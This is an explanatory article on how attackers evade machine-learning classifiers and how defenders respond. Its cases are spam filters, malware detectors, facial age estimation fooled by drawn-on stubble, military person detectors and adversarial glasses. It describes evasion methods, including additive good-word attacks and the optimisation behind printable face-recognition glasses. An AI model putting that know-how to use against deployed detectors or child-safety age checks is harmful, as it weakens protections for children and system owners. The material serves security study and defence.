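# How attackers evade image and malware classifiers that rely on superficial features, and how defenders respond

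## How attackers evade classifiers, and what makes a feature hard to imitate

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, a malware detector sorts program files into malicious and harmless ones, and an online age check sorts faces into adults and minors. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. It leaves the classifier itself unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data the classifier learns from.

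### Scores, thresholds and the cues that training rewards

A classifier first turns its input into features, which are measurable properties written as numbers: whether a certain word occurs in an email, how many sections a program file has, how bright a pixel is. It then combines the features into a score and compares the score with a threshold. In the simplest case, the linear one, each feature x_i has a weight w_i, and the score is

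s(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n.

The classifier flags x as malware if s(x) reaches the threshold t. A lower threshold catches more malware but also produces more false positives (harmless inputs flagged as malware).

A training procedure adjusts the weights so that the classifier makes as few errors as possible on a large collection of examples with known labels. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that people who train classifiers this way usually assume later inputs will statistically resemble the training examples, and that nobody will choose those inputs to cause trouble.

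Under that assumption, any cue that predicts the label is worth using. For example, the naive Bayes spam filter, an old and popular design, gives each word a weight of log[P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)], so a word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam gets a weight of about −2.3. The weight depends only on those two frequencies, not on how easily a spammer can add the word. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about classifiers in general. In its model, the quantity that training minimises depends on how well a feature correlates with the label, regardless of whether the feature survives tampering. A superficial feature is one that predicts the label in the training data even though anyone can add or remove it without changing what the thing is.

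Malware detectors rely heavily on such features. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained detectors for Windows programs to more than 90% accuracy and then examined which features drove their decisions. Malware authors often "pack" their files, compressing or encrypting the contents until the program runs. In the first experiment, all the malware was packed and none of the harmless software was. The top feature in four of five training runs was a short byte sequence that a common compiler leaves in ordinary code. It appeared in 3,018 of 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, presumably because packing had scrambled it.

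Mohammed and Zhang tried to fix this with better data, replacing unpacked harmless files with packed ones step by step until every file in the set was packed. The detector then relied on fragments of digital certificates, which the harmless files tended to contain. This shift from one superficial cue to another is more telling than their estimate that, across the experiments, 85–90% of the features that mattered had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. The estimate is rough because they sorted the features by hand and used a simplified decision tree in place of the real model.

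Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, found something similar in two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. They measured how much each region of a file contributed to each network's output. In harmless files, padding, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections, accounted for 26% of the total contribution in one network and 41% in the other. In malware, it accounted for 9% and 11%. The study covers only 420 files, and the harmless half came from a single installation of Windows 11, so the padding may partly reflect Microsoft's build tools. Still, padding does nothing when a program runs, so an attacker can fill it with any bytes.

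### Removing one's own cues and adding someone else's

An attacker can lower a classifier's score in two ways. They can remove the cues of their own class, as spammers did when they misspelled drug names, or they can keep those cues and add cues of the class they want to be assigned to.

A hypothetical malware detector gives a program 3 points if it encrypts the user's files and 2 points if it hides its window. It subtracts 1 point for each familiar harmless string the program contains, such as a line from a well-known licence notice, and flags any program that scores 2 or more. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment for the key. A piece of ransomware that also hides its window scores 5.

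| Change to the ransomware | Score | Alarm? | Still encrypts files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows its window | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Stops encrypting | 2 | Yes | No |
| Adds four harmless strings | 1 | No | Yes |

Removing suspicious features doesn't help the attacker much here. Making the program's window visible isn't enough to evade the detector, and ransomware stripped of its encryption is still caught, even though it can no longer hold files for ransom. Adding four harmless-looking strings does evade the detector, and the program does the same harm as before. The malicious features still count toward the score, but the irrelevant strings offset them. This is an additive attack, one that only adds harmless-looking content and removes nothing. Defenders can prevent it by ensuring that no addition can lower the score, though this has drawbacks of its own.

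### Good words

The invented detector is a small version of a real spam filter. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it delivered. They trained two filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, and set both to a false positive rate of 10%. Each filter amounts to a list of weights and a threshold.

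Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because spammers had already used so many of them that a random word made a message look more like spam. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, adding 112 of these words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 would do the same against maximum entropy. Those figures are for an attacker with no access to the filter. An attacker who could send it test messages and see which ones it blocked needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, but finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages.

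That last comparison shows a problem with choosing filters by accuracy. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in normal use, but it was easier to beat by testing because it had put very large weights on some words. A spammer who finds a word with a large negative weight can lower a message's spam score a lot by adding that one word.

A black-box attack, like this one, relies only on observing a model's answers, while a white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model. Researchers usually measure both by attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that are misclassified after the attack. When Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words per message from lists they had found by testing, the filters blocked 63% to 99.9% less spam, depending on the filter and the list.

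The one defence that Lowd and Meek found to work was retraining the filter on spam that contained the added words. This is an early case of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs that carry their true labels. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the padded spam as they had blocked of ordinary spam before. But the test was an easy one, because the added words had been chosen to fool the filters before retraining. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence being tested, and an adaptive spammer would query the retrained filter and draw up a new list of words. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that their defence depends on the filter's owner being able to retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which they "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

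Many current malware detectors have the same weakness as the spam filters of 2005. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that these detectors, including simple neural networks, begin by adding up a contribution from every feature they find in a program. Harmless features can then cancel out malicious ones, just as good words cancelled out spam words in those filters.

### What it costs to fake a feature

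The imitation cost of a feature is what an attacker must spend or give up, in money, effort or lost function, to fake or remove it. The four harmless strings beat the invented detector because their imitation cost was zero. Lowd and Meek already had a version of this idea in a companion work, *Adversarial Learning*, where a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. A sensible attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and so targets features with a large weight and a tiny cost, which lower the score most per unit of cost.

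Attackers can change some features with little time, effort or money. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) identified such features among those that researchers had used to detect spam accounts on Twitter. They included the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links, which spammers control because they write the tweets.

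Other features have a market price. Chen and colleagues collected 6,125 posts from an underground forum where people sell Twitter accounts. Accounts with names of four characters or fewer cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names, and prices rose with the number of followers. A spammer can still buy a large following, but doing so cuts into the thin profit on each message.

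Attackers cannot change some features without stopping the malware from working, such as the encryption in the ransomware example. A real case that comes close is cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses the visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Chen and colleagues judged only one of seven detection features easy to change. That feature is whether the page uses a hash function (a basic step in mining) from a known list, and an attacker can rename the function. The others record things like fast compiled code and many parallel processes, and mining without those is slow. A patient criminal could accept slow mining, but at some point the income would be too small to be worth the effort, even with free electricity.

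How hard a feature is to change also depends on the direction of the change and on who is making it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that removing a digital signature from a malicious file is easy, but adding a genuine one from Microsoft is not. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) add in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that some edits require the malware's source code. A criminal who rents malware may not have that code, and so may be unable to change features that the malware's author could change easily.

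### Accurate features can be cheap ones

There is no reason to expect the most predictive features to be the hardest to fake. Predictive power comes from frequencies in the training data, while how hard a feature is to imitate depends on prices, tools and criminal trades that the data do not record. Highly predictive features can be very easy to fake, but they can also be hard to fake. In the cryptojacking study, a model that ignored the one feature that was easy to fake still caught 99.8% of the malicious pages, with 0.3% false positives.

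Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, studied phishing websites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. They gave each feature an effort score based on how long it takes to change. A change that takes a day or less, such as editing the page's links, scores one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic, scores four. For each phishing site that a detector had caught, they then computed the lowest total score needed to evade it. Four kinds of model had accuracies between 92.7% and 96.5%. The median score was 2 for all four, the effort of turning one surface feature from suspicious to legitimate, so the more accurate models were no harder to evade at the median.

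Most of the edits were to three features that were easy to change. When the researchers kept only eight features, chosen mainly because they were slow to change, accuracy dropped to 87–90% and the median cost stayed at 2. Nearly every evasion started with the one easily changed feature left in the set, the state of the site's security certificate. If a classifier gives enough weight to one such feature, attackers can evade it even when the other seven are hard to change.

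Allagan and colleagues also prove that, for any type of model, if one edit of the lowest cost c lets a share α of the detected sites evade detection, then at least that share has an evasion cost of c or less. The strength of this result depends on the model, because α would be zero for a detector that gave the lowest-cost features no weight. The main evidence is therefore the measurements, which are limited by their reliance on the researchers' own cost estimates and a benchmark from 2015. Doubling the cost of the surface features doubled the median evasion cost but left the same three features on top, so the pattern does not depend on the exact estimates.

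### Lists of numbers and real objects

Changing a feature is often harder than editing a cell in a spreadsheet. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why by distinguishing feature space from problem space. Feature space contains the lists of numbers that a classifier receives, and problem space contains the real objects they come from, such as faces, files and programs. A function φ maps an object z to its features x = φ(z), and for software there is generally no way to reverse it. An attacker may therefore work out exactly which list of numbers would pass but have no program that produces it.

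The attacker therefore has to edit the program itself and check how its features change. Code copied from a harmless program also brings in features the attacker wasn't seeking, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They list four conditions for a real attack: the attacker must be able to make the change, the program must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human inspector, and the change must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. An attack that exists only in feature space may meet none of these conditions.

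The two spaces also call for different limits on how much an attacker may change. Research on images usually allows only small changes. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot show a stop sign that a neural network classifies as a yield sign after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. The limit makes sense for images because if someone painted "yield" across the sign, classifying it as a yield sign would no longer be a clear error. Gimenez and colleagues observe that the victim of malware never looks at the bytes. The file can double in size as long as it still runs and does its damage, so a guarantee that covers only small changes gives very little protection.

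Spam falls somewhere in between, because a person still has to be able to find the advertisement among the good words. An altered image has to look unchanged only if a person will see it. If only a camera and a program check a face, the attacker can alter it as crudely as they like.

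## Drawn-on facial hair and online age checks

Since July 2025, British law has required many websites and apps to protect children from harmful content, often by checking users' ages. In May 2026, Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents on online safety, published *The Online Safety Act*, a report on how families had fared since the rules took effect. In one of its focus groups, the mother of a 12-year-old boy said she had caught him drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil to get past an age check, which estimated his age as 15.

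Checks like this one use facial age estimation. The user looks into a camera, and a model estimates their age from the picture. The estimate is again a score that the service compares with a threshold, such as the minimum age of 13 that many social media platforms require.

The story is weak evidence that the pencil changed the result, because another 12-year-old boy told Internet Matters that the gaming platform Roblox had also put his age at 15, and he mentioned no disguise. Errors of that size are common. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the US standards institute NIST in which even the best algorithms of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by about 3 to 5 years on average.

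### How often children use disguises

Internet Matters heard of several cases in which drawn facial hair worked, but has no figure for how common it is. Its survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents took place in September and October 2025, months before the focus groups, and the published results don't count disguises. Farrant (2026), in *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, mentioned the moustaches in the same sentence as the survey's finding that a third of children had got around an age check in the past two months. Among the simpler methods that the survey did count, some 13% of children had entered a false birth date, 9% had used someone else's login, 8% had used someone else's device, and only 3% had used a random photo to pass a face check.

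The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. But its *Response to Internet Matters report* is right to stress that the most common way to get past age checks was to enter a false birth date, which doesn't involve fooling a classifier.

*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026), a survey commissioned by the British government, provides the closest available figure for the use of disguises. Of the 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 surveyed in May 2026, 24% said they had got past an age check by posing as someone else. Within that group, 45% had given a false birth date, 11% had used a parent's or relative's identification, and 6% had used altered images or disguises. The last group makes up between 1% and 2% of all the children surveyed. Only 26% of the children had ever encountered a face check,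 so most had never had a reason to use a disguise, and disguises may become more common if face checks do.

Since December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16 during the first few months of the rule. One girl said that somebody had passed a face scan in a Santa beard, and another knew a girl who had put on red lipstick. A 14-year-old boy had scanned his face in the dark, looking serious and sucking in his cheeks. A 15-year-old had heard that people were drawing on facial hair with mascara, and that any facial hair was enough to pass as an adult.

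Many of these stories are second-hand, and children probably retell the successes more often than the failures. Several of the 15 had needed no disguise, because no platform had checked them or because they had opened a new account with a false age. The stories do show that children find working disguises by trial and error and share them with friends. This is a black-box attack, so they don't need to understand the model. No person sees the scan, so even a disguise that wouldn't fool a shop assistant, such as a Santa beard, can work.

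### Stubble, lipstick and moustaches in the laboratory

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, measured how such disguises affect the models themselves. They took photographs of children from three public face datasets and used a program to draw beard stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up on each face. They kept the drawings crude to resemble what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. Researchers have also fooled face recognition with printed glasses, but unlike drawn-on stubble, these need a computed pattern on the frames.

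The researchers ran the original and altered pictures through seven models. Three (FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age) estimate age directly from images of faces. Two more, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, are models that match images with text, adapted to predict age groups. The last two, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, are general language models that accept images, and the researchers asked them how old the person looked.

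Sarridis and colleagues set the threshold at 13 years. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of children classified as under 13 by a model who were then classified as 13 or over once the drawing was added. It excludes children whom the model had already misclassified without the drawing. On the unaltered pictures, the models correctly classified an average of 87.9% of the children as under 13, so about one child in eight would have passed without any drawing.

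| Drawing | Average flip rate | Highest flip rate | Average change in estimated age | Average flip rate, realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% (MiVOLO) | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% (SigLIP2) | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% (MiVOLO) | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% (ViT-Age) | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

Stubble had the largest effect. MiVOLO did worst on photographs of children aged 3 to 9, with stubble adding 8.6 years to its average estimate. LLaVA-1.6 was the least affected model. Stubble flipped 7.3% of its decisions on one dataset and 1.4% or fewer on the other two. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that its training data or design may explain this, but they didn't test either explanation.

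Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain why drawn-on stubble fools some models more often than others. ViT-Age's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, almost the same as LLaVA's 3.2, yet on one dataset stubble flipped 37.3% of ViT-Age's decisions and only 7.3% of LLaVA's. A company choosing between the two by average error would have missed this difference. MetaCLIP2's estimates were off by 9 years, but stubble flipped fewer of its decisions on that dataset than of ViT-Age's, at 23.6%.

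The drawn moustache, which made the headlines, hardly worked. It even made MiVOLO more accurate on children, raising the share judged to be under 13 from 80.4% to 86.7% on one dataset and from 77.3% to 81.7% on another. The drawn moustache may have worked poorly because a flat dark shape on the upper lip doesn't look much like the moustaches in the training photographs. Consistent with that, the average flip rate rose from 2.5% to 15.7% when Sarridis and colleagues used an image generator to add realistic moustaches. It isn't clear whether a pencilled moustache looks more like the drawn version or the generated one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the boy in the focus group was lucky.

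The drawings also worked better on some children than on others. In the one dataset that Sarridis and colleagues broke down by group, stubble flipped 24.0% of decisions about Indian children and 23.7% of those about Black children, compared with 17.7% for white children and 13.9% for East Asian children. Lipstick worked best on Black children, flipping 11.4% of decisions. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for every drawing, with the widest gap for eye make-up (4.8% against 2.4%) and almost none for moustaches (2.0% against 1.9%). These figures have no margins of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that a face check can protect some groups of children less than others when they wear disguises.

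### A real sign of age that is easy to fake

A beard is good evidence of age, because puberty causes it. This distinguishes facial hair from the superficial features in the malware studies, such as the padding in a program file, which has no bearing on whether the program is harmful. People also use facial hair to guess a stranger's age, and they are usually right to. Sarridis and colleagues separate it on these grounds from spurious cues such as blond hair, which a model trained on celebrity photographs can use as a shortcut to guess gender.

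Stubble is an effect of age, but a child can draw it on with a make-up pencil, and a model that infers age from stubble will then get the age wrong. A feature can therefore be causally related to what a security check measures and still be unreliable, if the people being checked can fake it and want the check to give the wrong answer.

This also limits how defenders can fix the problem. More varied data can weaken a spurious cue. For example, training on photographs of many blond men would teach a model that blond hair is weak evidence of gender. Unaltered photographs can't do the same for stubble, because 10-year-olds don't have any. The model would have to train on attacked images, in which someone has added stubble to children's faces.

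### Retraining on altered faces

Sarridis and colleagues tried this kind of adversarial training. They left the seven models unchanged and used them only to turn each face into a list of features. They then trained a small two-layer neural network on those features to separate underage faces from older ones, and mixed altered pictures of children, labelled as underage, into its training data. They scored the network by the share of children it recognised as underage under whichever of the four drawings caused the most errors.

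MiVOLO was the weakest model before retraining, recognising only 29.8% of the children with drawn-on stubble in the test photographs. Ordinary training on MiVOLO's features, using altered pictures equal to 1% of the underage examples, brought the worst-case score to 59.2%. A method called BPA, which groups similar training pictures and adjusts how much each group counts, raised it to 93.0%. The other six models scored between 89.2% and 95.6% with BPA. Stubble now flipped only 3.7% of the decisions based on MiVOLO's features. The features evidently held enough information to tell a child with drawn-on stubble from an adult, but the original model had used it poorly.

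But the test contained only children. A classifier that rejected everyone would have scored 100%, and Sarridis and colleagues give no figure for how many adults their retrained classifiers reject. Every altered picture in the training data showed a child, so the network may have learned to treat drawn-on lipstick or stubble as a sign of childhood. That would be a new superficial feature, and it could cause the classifier to reject adults wearing lipstick. The test pictures also had the same four kinds of computer-drawn overlay as the training pictures. As with the retrained spam filters of 2005, nobody tried an adaptive attack, such as a different style of beard.

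All the disguises in this experiment were digital, unlike real make-up, which smudges, catches the light and moves with the face. The seven models were research models tested on their own, whereas a platform can combine a face estimate with other information about the account. Still, commercial products are not necessarily more secure. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested the age checks on adult websites in four European countries and found that none of the ten companies offering face estimation withstood everything it tried.

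### Checking for a live face

Many services add a liveness check to detect signs that a living person is in front of the camera. It may prompt the user to turn their head or move closer, or it may detect the traces a screen leaves when filmed. It is meant to stop people from holding up a photograph, a video or a video game character, all of which British and Australian children have described as ways past age checks.

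A liveness check can confirm that a real face is present, so it doesn't stop someone with a drawn-on moustache. It also can't tell whether the face belongs to the account holder. A 16-year-old boy told Nansen and colleagues that when Snapchat asked his little sister for a face scan, he did it for her.

A "challenge age" is more useful against make-up. Some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal limit is 18. An online service can similarly require a second proof of age from anyone whose estimated age is below a threshold set above the legal limit. A disguise then has to add many more years. The stubble in the experiment added 2.9 years on average, enough to get a child who looks 11 past a limit of 13 but not a child who looks 16 past a threshold of 25. The higher threshold would help less with MiVOLO, whose age estimates rose by about 7 to 9 years when stubble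 was added.

Adults who look young face the extra checks. The margin is also hard to apply at an age limit of 13, since many of the teenagers it would catch have no document to show. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends both liveness checks and a challenge age for services that must keep out under-18s. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services. Most had measures against circumvention, such as liveness checks, but some had omitted either liveness checks or a challenge age.

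Face checks also reduce privacy for everyone, including the adults they are not meant to stop. Lueks and colleagues dispute the industry's claim that the method is privacy-friendly, because users have to send an image of their face to a company that usually didn't have one before. In an Australian survey they cite, only about 38% of adults were comfortable proving their age with a face scan or voice recording. Software on the user's phone could estimate age and send only the result, but the service would then have to trust whatever the phone reported.

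### Combining several signals

A service can also use age inference, which estimates a user's age from account activity, such as the videos they watch, the messages they write and the friends they have. Lueks and colleagues think this is probably hard to get around, because a relative can show their face to the camera for a few seconds but can't easily supply an account's whole history. Age inference can also run continuously, so it might detect when an adult hands a verified account to a child.

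Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well age inference works, and they doubt that behaviour can reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. New accounts also have no history to analyse. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of the systems in use on social media and reports that they may have missed large numbers of children. Age inference also requires a platform to monitor what people do, and gives it a reason to collect more data. Only about 16% of adults in the Australian survey were comfortable with that.

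How much a service gains from using several signals depends on how it combines them. Suppose a face check wrongly admits 20% of the children who try it, a document check wrongly admits 10%, and the two fail independently. If users have to pass both, 2% of children get through (0.2 × 0.1). If passing either one is enough, 28% of children who try both get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), which is worse than either check alone.

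In practice, services often let users choose how to prove their age. Those in Ofcom's sample offered three methods on average, and Ofcom encourages this because it keeps the service open to people who lack, say, a credit card. But a child can also choose whichever method is easiest to fool, much as the phishing sites in Allagan and colleagues' study could evade detection through one easily changed feature. Requiring every method would shut out adults who fail any one of them. Even then, the 2% would be too optimistic, because an older brother who is willing to do the face scan may also lend his passport.

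### Digitally signed proof of age

Websites can check a signed proof of age instead of estimating age from a face. A trusted issuer, such as a bank or a government office, verifies a person's age once and puts a credential on their phone. The credential includes a digital signature, a number that only the issuer can compute because it requires a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Software companies sign their programs in the same way. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone uses the credential to construct a proof, and the website verifies that the proof is based on a genuine signature.

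Make-up doesn't help an attacker get past a signed credential, and neither does editing the credential, since any change invalidates the signature. The best designs also reveal very little. Lueks and colleagues describe credentials that let a phone prove that its user is over 18 without disclosing a name or birth date. The issuer can't see where people use them, and websites can't use them to recognise returning visitors. These designs rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. Issuing batches of single-use tokens is simpler, but the issuer may then be able to trace where each person uses them.

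The signature guarantees only that the issuer vouched for the user's age, and the issuer may have been wrong. If the issuer relied on a face estimate, a child with convincing drawn-on stubble has to fool the check only once and can then use the credential for as long as it remains valid.

Adults who help children get past age checks are an even bigger problem. They can complete the check on the child's phone, or set up a phone as their own and hand it over. Lueks and colleagues conclude that stronger cryptography would be "of very little help" against this. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents said they had actively helped their child get past an age check, and another 9% said they had let it happen. Tying a credential to its owner's body or device would make it harder to lend, but Lavermicocca and colleagues point out that this can make the owner identifiable again.

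Signed proof also excludes people. It often starts from an identity document, and Lueks and colleagues note that younger children, homeless people, migrants and visitors from abroad, among others, are less likely to have a suitable one. Signed proof may also require a fairly recent phone. Asking users to upload the document avoids the need for a credential but creates a collection of documents worth stealing. In 2025, a breach at a company working for the chat platform Discord exposed images of government identity documents.

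Very few online age checks use digital identity so far. Lavermicocca and colleagues examined 154 adult websites and found none that accepted a national electronic identity. On the pornography sites in Ofcom's sample, 2% of completed checks used a digital identity service of any kind, while 68% used face estimation. One company dropped its digital identity option after a week because users were giving up partway through.

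## Disguised soldiers, covered aircraft and printed glasses

A person detector marks where people appear in a camera image. Armies want to use these programs to warn soldiers when somebody approaches, but in at least one test, US Marines got past one with improvised disguises such as a cardboard box. The Marines had to guess what would work, but someone with a copy of the model can calculate a disguise, as researchers have done with glasses, face paint and clothing.

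### Somersaults, a cardboard box and a fir tree

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the test as part of Squad X, a programme developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's January 2023 article *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected.

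Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that all eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a stripped fir tree. The account doesn't describe the other three.

Scharre attributes this to distributional shift, which occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data. Everyone in the training data was walking, so a walking shape was a reliable sign of a person there. The shape was a superficial feature because people can also move in other ways, such as rolling along the ground. Root pointed out that this is a bigger problem with people than with tanks, because a tank looks much the same whether or not it is moving, while a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon.

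The somersaults and the box probably worked for different reasons. Training on pictures of people in more postures could teach a detector to recognise a somersaulting person, but it wouldn't help with the box, because the camera image showed no person. A human guard would still have been suspicious, because boxes don't normally move.

The story is an anecdote with no published data. Nobody has reported how often the detector missed people who walked up to it undisguised, so it's unclear how much the disguises helped. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, let alone later.

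### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with long-range drones. It had also begun to use missiles that take an infrared image of the target area at the end of their flight and compare it with stored images. Observers disagreed about whether the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from explosions or to confuse the missiles.

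In 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a panel discussion that with the tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as confirmation of Russia's motive.

Her statement was only about how computer vision models handle a picture of a plane taken from above, and she gave no error rates and named no missile. A missile's infrared seeker uses a different kind of image and may match it differently. Even if tyres do confuse a seeker, The War Zone reports no case of a missile missing an aircraft because of them.

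Moore was mainly concerned with how long it takes to update a model. If retraining a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings takes six months, the other side can put something else there the next day. Spam filter operators had the same problem in 2005. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) describes what slows retraining at intelligence agencies. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they need, and approval procedures prevent changes to a model after it has passed. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that studies satellite imagery, argues for faster adoption of computer vision and gives no measurements of how quickly models go out of date.

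### How to calculate a pair of glasses

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that patterned glasses could fool face recognition. They attacked neural networks that take a photograph and estimate the probability that it shows each person they were trained to recognize. The wearer could try to be identified as anyone else, which is called dodging, or as a particular other person, which is called impersonation.

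For both aims, the attacker uses a quantity called the loss, L(x, c), which is low when the network gives person c a high probability. Let r be the change that the coloured frames make to the photograph x. To impersonate a target t, the attacker chooses r to make L(x + r, t) as small as possible. To dodge, the attacker makes L(x + r, self) as large as possible. A program starts with frames of a single colour and calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. It then changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction and repeats this many times. This is a white-box attack, because the calculation requires the network's internal weights.

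A pattern that works on a computer may not work once someone prints and wears it. When Sharif and colleagues let the program alter the whole face, it succeeded every time with changes too small to see, averaging 1.7 units per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by 22.9 units on average, which would obscure changes that small. They therefore altered only the glasses frames, about 6% of the image, and allowed much larger changes there.

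The pattern also has to survive changes of pose, since the wearer's head turns and the glasses slip. The program therefore looked for one pattern that worked across a whole set X of photographs of the wearer, with the frames in slightly different positions. For impersonation, the full problem was to find the r that minimises

Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r),

where the sum runs over all the photographs in X. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low avoids sharp contrasts that a camera would not capture accurately. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much these two penalties count.

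Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair to print. The researchers tested the frames on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Without the frames, both networks had correctly identified every photograph of the three.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging success | Impersonation target | Impersonation success | Success with a confidence threshold |
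|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 16.1% (larger frames) | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier because any wrong answer counted as a success. Impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. The last column shows the results when the system accepts a name only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The thresholds stopped two of the six impersonations completely and made two others less reliable. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (Sharif, 2019) reports that they also rejected about 8% of correct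 identifications.

Wearer C couldn't dodge the smaller network until he wore larger frames, which covered 10% of the image. He was the only one of the ten people it was trained to recognize who wore glasses in the training photographs. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network learned to associate any glasses with him. If so, its reliance on a superficial feature made this attack harder.

Three people wore the glasses in the experiment, keeping a neutral expression at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They were photographed without glasses or with the patterned frames, but not with plain frames of the same shape, so the thick frames themselves may have caused some of the dodging. In a separate test on Face++, a commercial face recognition service, Sharif found that randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several images. Thick frames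 alone are a less plausible explanation for the impersonations, such as that of a 41-year-old man whom the network repeatedly identified as Milla Jovovich.

The Face++ test also showed that impersonation doesn't always require access to the model. The attack used only the service's answers and succeeded for all four pairs of people tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair. But the glasses were added to the images digitally rather than printed.

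### Face recognition in 2026

Face recognition has improved since 2016, and newer experiments give more mixed results. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted calculated patterns of stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people. Each pattern was the same for everyone. They took 1,120 photographs and tested ten face recognition models.

The models' average accuracy was 99.5% on unpainted faces, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best calculated pattern. The random pattern is the control that the glasses experiment lacked, and it shows that most of the drop came from calculating the pattern rather than from the paint itself. Accuracy varied widely between models. Two versions of FaceNet, an older design, fell to 49% and 55%, while all three transformers, a newer type of neural network, stayed above 90%.

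The paint looked far more effective in simulation than on real faces. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the best pattern to existing photographs, average accuracy fell to 26.2%, compared with 80.2% on real painted faces. Attack success rates measured only in simulation can therefore be much too high.

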